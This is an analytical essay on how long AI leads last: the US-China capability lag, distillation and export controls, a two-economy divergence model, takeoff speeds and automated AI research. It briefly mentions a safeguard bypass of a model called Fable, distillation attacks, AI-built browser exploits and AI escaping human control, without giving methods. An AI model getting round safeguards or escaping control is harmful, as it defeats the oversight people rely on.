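Epoch thinks its estimates may understate the true lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe a similar experience in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). K3 scored higher overall than Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

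Developers' own results need to be read with particular care. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. According to scaling01, none of the 35 tested hacking or work with very long documents, and none seriously tested mathematics.

The public record also leaves out models that laboratories have not yet released. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it waited 218 days to release it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public only got Fable 5, a closely related model with more safeguards, in June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 on its release day would still have been about three and a half months behind what Anthropic had internally.

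Chinese developers also test models before release, so only the difference between American and Chinese release delays should count toward the lag. According to scaling01, more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, and GPT-4's was longer than Fable's. Delays may therefore affect the size of the lag without explaining why it appears to have narrowed.

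However, AISI probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

### Thirteen changes of leader

Among American laboratories, first place on Epoch's index has changed hands often. OpenAI led from March 2023 with GPT-4. Combining Epoch's published scores with the score scaling01 gives for Fable 5 yields 13 changes by June 2026:

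| Date | New leader | Model | Lead over the previous best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Under 1 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1 to 2 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 to 2 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6 to 7 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 to 2 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2 to 3 |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | Under 1 |
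| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2 to 3 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 to 4 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | Under 1 |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 1 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 to 2 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Under 1 |

The exact number of lead changes is uncertain because Epoch revises old scores as new results arrive. Its December 2025 scores, for instance, put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2, but later scores reversed the order. If a new leader has to be more than one point ahead, the number falls from 13 to six.

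Even six changes of leader in just over three years make it hard to believe that a company can secure the lead by building the best model at the right moment. OpenAI's longest unbroken lead was the year after GPT-4, and no later lead lasted much more than six months.

OpenAI was nonetheless in first place for about four-fifths of the period, because it regained the lead six times. The consumer brands that Golder, Irwin and Mitra studied almost never regained a lost lead. A brand's lead depends partly on customers' habits, which take years to rebuild, but a laboratory can regain first place on an index with a single release.

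Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck predicted a lead that nobody could close. The record so far gives some support to a weaker claim, that a small group can stay ahead for years even if no member leads for long. Four American companies have shared first place, and no Chinese or open-weight model has held it alone. However, the group's lead over outsiders has been a matter of months.

### How DeepSeek and others caught up

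In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's full o1 model. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the computation.

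R1 did not close the gap completely. Cloutier and colleagues put it about 12 points behind on a scale where the best model of the period scored 100. An updated R1 closed that initial gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and others then work out how it did so. The time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each era has roughly halved from one era to the next. In the latest era, in which models act as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But this trend rests on only three eras, and the researchers chose different models and benchmarks for each.

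Most followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch's essay examines which catch-up methods could offset a tenfold difference. Only methods that help followers more than leaders can close the gap.

Followers can invent better methods themselves. A shortage of chips pushes them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has published several important techniques. But testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power, and the richest companies can pay more for researchers. According to Epoch's essay, there is no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than leaders.

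Followers can also copy methods from published papers, hire people who know those methods, or work out how a released model was probably built. Just knowing that something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models, and researchers move in both directions.

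Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, favours followers more clearly. The follower needs only the outputs of a model that the leader has paid to develop. About 4 billion tokens of output were enough to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

In its essay, Epoch guesses that distillation could reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold. If it cut that need to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would shrink to 2.5-fold, which would help a lot but not close the gap.

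Distillation has other limits. R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test. A distilled model that used almost as many parameters per token scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Followers probably still need to do their own large-scale training by trial and error to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Distillation also relies on the leader's outputs, so it helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake.

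Followers can compete on price in the meantime, because a given level of capability gets cheaper. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched earlier frontier performance within a year. In AISI's network attack test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and cost $46 per run, compared with about $85. But followers' prices can rise as their models approach the frontier. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

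### What slows followers down

Leaders can make distillation harder by limiting who uses their best models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. In July 2026 it urged the US government to tighten export controls, saying that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter controls, and nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped its rivals.

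Blocking suspicious accounts may not be enough to prevent distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that it is harder to stop followers from buying other people's conversations with a model. A developer can keep a model entirely private, but then it earns nothing from selling access.

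The US government has also restricted access to models directly. In 2026 it temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it initially told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. K3 still arrived months before analysts expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

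Chips are probably the larger obstacle. Export controls and limited domestic production restrict how much computing Chinese companies can use, while American companies are building data centres with millions of GPUs. Chinese developers can get around some of these limits by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Epoch's essay guessed that the gap in overall computing had not changed much, which would explain why the lag in capability had not changed much either. In the equation for gaps that diffusion erodes, American companies have been adding to their lead about as fast as followers have been reducing it.

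In its essay, Epoch considered it unlikely that the gap would narrow much over the next two or three years, but was less sure about the longer term. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. That would still be within the range Epoch measured between 2023 and 2025.

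### When progress speeds up

If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. The gap is already large in software, where the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a follower seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long as the leader's.

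How much a larger gap matters depends on what people use the models for. A company that needs a model to process invoices can switch to a follower's model as soon as it is good enough, however far ahead the frontier is. The same applies to some dangerous uses. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Stronger closed models do not make those attacks less effective, although defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses first.

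Relative capability matters more in a direct contest, such as between a hacker and a defender or between two companies designing the same product. A lag of a few months could be a serious disadvantage there, especially if AI also speeds up the leader's research.

Copying faster can shorten followers' lag only so far. Even if they understood a new method on the day a rival released it, they would still need to train a model with it, which Epoch's essay supposes might take three months. If capability doubled every month, frontier capability would grow eightfold in that time.

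## RAND's model of two rival economies: when a head start grows

A follower can stay within months of the frontier and still fall behind economically, because the leader may use AI more widely or build far more data centres. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek, whose efficient methods narrowed the gap in capability. Efficient training doesn't give a country more data centres or necessarily get more of its companies to use AI.

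A large gap in income could also matter politically. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson explores whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing everyone else, without acting aggressively or breaking international norms.

Sytsma built a mathematical model of two economies to find out when a temporary head start in artificial general intelligence would keep growing after its original cause disappeared.

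### The three gaps

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in three respects. Technology (x) is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system supplies it. Deployment (z) is how much AI labour the economy uses alongside its people. An economy with two AI workers per person, each as productive as a person, has three units of labour where it used to have one. Hardware (h) is the capacity to run AI. All the gaps are in logarithms, and they change as follows:

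technology: dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (z − h, when z is larger)

hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, an outside advantage that lasts for some months and then fades. The technology gap also changes through its own momentum or decay (λ₁) and through learning from deployment (β). The deployment gap grows because people use better technology more widely (ρ), and it shrinks as the follower adopts AI too (λ₂). Its growth slows when the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants (τ). The hardware gap grows as the leader invests some of its extra income (μ) and shrinks as the follower catches up (λ₃).

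The income gap, y, depends on technology, deployment and the gap in ordinary capital such as factories, k:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as its rival's and its labour force, including AI, is 1.5 times as large. If investment responds quickly, the leader becomes three times as rich. If its stock of ordinary capital has not yet changed, it is only about 2.2 times as rich. Sytsma shows that slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop the gaps in technology and deployment from widening.

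| Term | What it measures | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses value (low end); estimates for automated AI research (high end) |
| λ₂ | Decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λ₃ | Decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to about −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
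| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No data |
| ρ | Deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 | No data |
| μ | Investment of extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |

### When technology and deployment feed each other

If hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. Even if each gap would decay on its own, the two grow together when:

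β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

In words, learning from deployment times deployment from quality has to exceed the product of the two decay rates.

Suppose both gaps decay at a rate of 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If both feedbacks are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. A leader 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would take about seven years to lose half its lead, compared with three and a half years without feedback.

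If both feedbacks are 0.9, the gaps grow at a rate of 0.7 a year. A 10% lead in each would become a more than twentyfold lead within five years. When the two feedbacks are equal, a lead grows only if they exceed 0.2, the value that exactly matches the decay.

As with a single gap, the size of the head start does not affect whether the gaps grow.

The model represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λ₁. The technology gap then reinforces itself, and the gaps grow however weak the other feedbacks are.

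### The reinvestment loop

No economy could build data centres fast enough for a lead to grow more than twentyfold in five years. Once the leader runs short of hardware, it can learn only from the AI it can run, and the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation.

Sytsma argues that a shortage like this can protect the leader, though one might expect it to help the follower. The leader's better technology makes it richer, and it spends part of the extra income on chips and data centres. It can then run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. The follower needs the same hardware but has less money to buy it. Samsung's reinvestment in memory chips worked in much the same way.

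When investment responds quickly, this loop makes the gaps grow if:

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

With decay rates of 0.2, a β of 0.9 and a μ of 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1), which equals 0.02. The gaps still grow, but they double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

The loop can make the gaps grow only with heavy investment. At the same decay rates, μ must be above about 0.033, even with β at its maximum of 1. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending more than 3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, or 8% if β is 0.3. In late 2025, global spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about $410 billion a year, roughly 0.4% of world GDP. Sytsma compares the top of the range to wartime mobilisation.

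### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and investment speed, drawing the values at random from the ranges in the table. At the average speed, a three-month head start puts the leader about 13% ahead in each respect, and a 24-month head start makes it about 2.7 times as good.

Sytsma classed a run as convergent if its gaps would eventually close, and picked out the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years:

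| Head start | Convergent, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Convergent, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

About a fifth of runs converged regardless of the length of the head start, as the test for divergence would suggest. With 500 runs per group, differences of two or three percentage points are probably due to chance. A longer head start mattered because the gaps that grew were larger to begin with, so more of them reached the hundredfold mark in time.

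A hundredfold gap in GDP is extreme. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years to reach it. If the leader then put 10% of its income into AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire GDP on it each year.

The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the group, diverged but had not reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantage too, because their gaps would keep growing. Yet after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower, which is hard to call decisive on any timescale that governments plan for.

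Convergence can be just as slow. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, with decay rates of 0.15, moderate feedbacks and scarce hardware, the gaps eventually close but take more than 30 years to halve. For the first few decades, a follower might be better off in a slowly diverging world than in a slowly converging one.

The runs split so sharply between small and enormous gaps because the logarithm of the gap grows exponentially. At a growth rate of 0.25, a leader goes from 1.3 to 100 times as rich as its rival in less than 12 years. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold therefore added only about one percentage point to the share of extreme runs.

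Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. The reinvestment loop was responsible for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for only two, because a shortage of hardware soon limits wider deployment. Runs with self-improving technology typically took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap, though some took only three, compared with about 14.5 years for the others.

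### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma then tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" means limiting where the leader can sell its AI, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20, in runs that would otherwise have reached it:

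| Policy | Strength | Runs with self-improving technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs where strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it.

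The contrast between the two columns follows largely from how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. In runs where λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, that usually leaves it well above zero, so the technology gap still contributes to its own growth. A policy that cut λ₁ by 0.3 would look far more effective. The results therefore show that small reductions in self-improvement don't help much, but they don't show whether larger reductions are possible.

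Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving technology, where strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower acted early and much less often if it acted later. It fits the other runs less well. In those, weak denial succeeded 30% of the time and strong denial 93% when both started at the same point, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

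In the model, denial also costs the follower nothing and always works to some degree. In reality, a country with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader couldn't easily replace. So far, the leader has imposed the main restrictions. US limits on chip sales to China would tend to preserve or widen the leader's advantage in this model.

### How much the ranges decide

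In a summary of the report, Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", since 40% to 60% of simulations reached a hundredfold gap. But these percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is above zero, where the model's equations make the two economies diverge. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion are arguing about whether λ₁ is above zero.

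A hundredfold gap was much more common in runs with a positive λ₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-improving technology, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, which is between 5% and 6%. Someone who sees a 10% chance that self-improvement is strong enough to make λ₁ positive should therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases, rather than the roughly 50% found across all runs. At a 50% chance, the figure is about 42%.

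The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a short calculation that draws on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Improvements in AI software have had about the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposed that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive as a gap after rivals had copied what they could:

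0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This seems to measure something different from λ₁. It is the constant speed at which the gap would widen while only the leader had automated its research. In the model, λ₁ multiplies the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. The two give the same speed only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The calculation also assumes that the follower hasn't automated its own research, and the model keeps λ₁ fixed for 20 years. If the follower automated its research some months after the leader, the leader's advantage from automation would last for months. AI is already speeding up AI research, but that alone doesn't show that the leader would keep the benefit to itself for long.

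### How much producers learn from experience

The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. If both gaps decay at a rate of 0.2, about 83% of random draws of β and ρ between 0 and 1 pass the flywheel test. Sytsma acknowledges there is no direct evidence on these feedbacks for AGI, but economists have measured learning by doing in other advanced industries.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers 32 makers of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Early in a new chip's life, a factory may have to throw away as much as 90% of its output, but with experience that share can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They found that costs fell by an average of 20% each time accumulated production doubled.

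Much of this learning reached competitors. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another company. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so most companies learned more from other companies' production than from their own. Knowledge spread as easily between countries as between companies in the same country, and Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

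Suppose a leader has made 20 million chips, a follower 10 million and everyone else 70 million. If a company learns 0.3 times as much from another company's chip as from one of its own, the leader's effective experience is 20 + 0.3 × 80, or 44 million chips, and the follower's is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37 million. The leader's costs are then about 5% lower than the follower's. If companies learned only from their own production, the leader's costs would be 20% lower.

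A steady lead in production also gives a limited advantage under a learning curve. If the leader always makes twice as many chips as the follower, its accumulated output settles at twice the follower's and the cost gap stops growing, much like the data advantage in web search. In Sytsma's equation, by contrast, a deployment gap adds to the technology gap every year, and only decay limits how large the technology gap gets.

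A rough way to compare the two is to find the β that would produce the same final gap. With a decay rate of 0.2, a 20% cost advantage corresponds to a β of about 0.06, and a 5% advantage to less than 0.02. The average β in the simulations was 0.5. With a β of 0.06, the development flywheel starts only if ρ is above 0.6, and with a β of 0.02 it can't start within Sytsma's ranges.

AI might learn from use much faster than a chip factory does, because an improvement made for one customer can reach all the others within days. But this effect would have to be very large to bring β near the middle of the range.

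### Whether experience carries over to the next generation

A lead built on learning lasts only if old experience helps with new products. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chip meaningfully helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K chip, the third generation in the study, without having made the previous one, while five others left. Because product cycles lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow expected any gains from promoting the industry to be short-lived.

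More recent evidence is less discouraging for leaders. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) studied factories that make processors and other non-memory chips to order, using data from 2004 to 2019. In a February 2026 revision, they estimated a learning rate of about 22% and found that experience with one chip technology helped with others. Their example is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose years of making older chips have made the newest ones easier to produce.

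These estimates are unstable, however. An earlier version of the study put the learning rate at 3.4%, or 4.7% when experience from other technologies was included, according to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). The data also show only the country where a chip was made, so the researchers had to treat each country as a single producer.

Goldberg and colleagues also found strong learning across borders, but they stress that it isn't automatic. It probably comes from licensing, foreign investment, joint research and customers who work with factories in several countries, and companies or governments can cut these links. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which helps explain China's trouble in reaching the frontier. Sytsma's decay rates therefore depend partly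 on policy, because a leader could make its lead fade more slowly by keeping its knowledge at home.

That would be easier if the knowledge were already hard to move. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they developed it. It also found that learning came from deliberate efforts to reduce defects, not simply from making more chips. If AI is similar, wide deployment won't improve a leader's technology much unless the leader invests in learning from it.

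Learning can also help a follower overtake the leader. *Drive Down the Cost*, by Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, estimates a learning rate of 9.2% for electric car batteries. China required subsidised cars to use domestic batteries, and the extra production helped BYD and CATL cut their costs faster than Panasonic and Samsung, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI. The policy worked because of its timing, and Barwick and colleagues estimate that it would have harmed China's overall welfare if it had come five years later.

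The economy with the best AI models may therefore not gain the most from deployment. Sytsma makes a similar point about China, whose ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models.

### Workers, trade and time

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. An appendix relaxes this, but only for cases where AI and people remain fairly good substitutes. The amount of effective labour per person is:

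(1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the amount of AI labour per person, and σ measures how easily AI can replace people. Suppose A is 100 in the leading economy and 10 in the other. With perfect substitution, the leader has 9.2 times as much effective labour. If σ is 2, which the appendix allows, it has 7 times as much. But if σ is 0.5, so that AI and people mostly complement each other, the leader has only 9% more. Better technology would still make the leader richer, but adding AI workers would do very little. A few essential tasks that only people can do might therefore prevent most of the divergence that deployment would otherwise cause.

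The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, so the leader keeps all the income its AI produces. In practice, competition passes much of the benefit to customers, some of them abroad. Battery makers, for example, kept only a small share of the gains from their own learning. A follower that imported cheap AI services would become richer too, although it might have less reason to develop its own.

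The model has only two economies, so no third country can supply the follower with chips or join it in an alliance. It also leaves out war, AI systems that escape human control, and workers who lose their jobs and vote to slow deployment. Most of these omissions probably make lasting dominance look more likely than it is. Leaving out immigration could have the opposite effect, if skilled people would move to the richer economy.

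The assumption of constant parameters matters most for whether a lead becomes permanent. A positive feedback that stays the same for 20 years will produce an enormous gap, but the feedbacks in a real economy would change as technologies mature, governments respond and one bottleneck replaces another. The preface to Sytsma's report describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold. The report's conclusion is more cautious, stating that decisive economic advantage does not mean that outcomes are permanent, because regimes can shift and a follower can in principle still contest the lead.

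It would also be hard to tell from outside which regime the world was in. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a simpler model in which poorer countries adopt AI a fixed number of years late. The same delay produces a larger income gap when growth speeds up, as it does with lags in AI capability. If both economies grow at 2% a year, a follower five years behind has an income about 9% lower than the leader's. If both grow at 25%, the leader is about three times as rich. The gap stops widening once growth is steady, but until then it could easily look like the start of a decisive economic advantage.

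## Automated AI research: whether a lead of months could become decisive

In RAND's model, the enormous gaps came almost entirely from technology leads that reinforce themselves. Automated AI research is the most plausible way for a lead to do that, because each generation of automated researchers could build a better one. The resulting rapid progress, known as an intelligence explosion, might give the leader what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. Or followers might go through the same explosion a few months later.

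### Sudden and gradual takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether a short lead becomes decisive depends on the speed of takeoff, the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. If takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts for decades, followers have time to copy the leader, so several projects would probably go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

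The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected takeoff to be gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that version to bring much of the same growth and military strength. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the essay revisited some older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson.

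Many people concluded from this that no single project could take over the world. It would have to out-innovate everyone else combined, while followers could buy its technology, steal it or form a coalition against it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's premise but not this conclusion. Christiano had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. One new warship, for example, could sometimes defeat a fleet of the previous type. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thought a company could plausibly get that far ahead, and gave at least a 30% chance that some project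 would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

To keep such a lead, a company would have to hide its own discoveries while using everyone else's. England tried this during the Industrial Revolution and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But a company leaks less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Kokotajlo also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, since they depend on people and institutions.

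The historical comparison is weaker than it looks. A modern army depends on fuel, spare parts and trade, which the Germany of 1939 would have struggled to find in 1910. Kokotajlo also wrote that a six-month lead would be equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, however, six months would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to match the 30-year lead in the comparison.

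Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in the original argument. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo compares the leader and follower to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

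### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose a leader is four months ahead when it automates its research and becomes four times as fast. The follower continues at the old speed for four months, until it reaches the same point and automates too. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 4 × 4 = 16 months at the old speed, so the gap has quadrupled. But the follower is now four times as fast too and can cover that gap in four months, so it is still four months behind.

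The table shows where the two sides would be a year after the leader automates, under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap (months of former progress) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody automates | 4 | 4 |
| Both become four times as fast, the follower four months later | 16 | 4 |
| Speed keeps rising (4, 8, then 16 times the old speed, for four months each) | 64 | 4 |
| Returns diminish (4, 2, then 1 times the old speed, for four months each) | 4 | 4 |
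| The leader's methods leak after one month | 7 | Just under 2 |
| Both automate on the same day | 4 | 1 |
| The follower has less computing power and becomes only three times as fast | 24 | 6 |

As research speeds up, the capability gap grows much larger but the lag stays the same, because the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later. With diminishing returns, the gap returns to its original size. A leak shortens the lag if the follower can use the leader's methods with its own weaker model. Selling the AI researcher to everyone also shortens the lag, because both sides could then automate on the same day.

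The lag grows only in the last row, where the follower is slower even after it automates. A lead measured in time therefore keeps growing only if the leader keeps an advantage, such as more chips or access to better ideas.

Public research tends to shorten the lag. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries everyone can use, faster public research speeds up both the leader and its rivals. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

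The capability gap probably matters most in direct contests such as hacking. The lag matters a lot for weapons and factories, because they take time to build. A leader that designed a much better missile would have only four months to produce it before the follower could design one too.

### Whether automated research would keep accelerating

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers whether automated research could keep speeding up without new chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

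The outcome depends on a number usually written r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Let S be the software's efficiency. If AI does all the research and the amount it can do is proportional to S, then:

growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

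| r | Time for each doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 59 months |
| 1 | The same as the last | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter than the last | 20 months |

Eth and Davidson concluded from evidence on past improvements in algorithms that the feedback from automating AI research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also examined two other obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of computing power.

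The need for experiments could raise the value of r required for progress to accelerate. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, ten times as much labour would produce only about 3.2 times as much research. If each experiment always needed the same amount of computing power, r would have to be above 2. But if that amount fell in proportion to improvements in software, the threshold would return to 1.

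Eth and Davidson think workarounds like this could allow a runaway loop despite both obstacles. It's hard to know whether they would be enough, because a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. If large experiments remain essential, the company with the most chips will have an advantage over one that automates first but has fewer chips.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

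The best public evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

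Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

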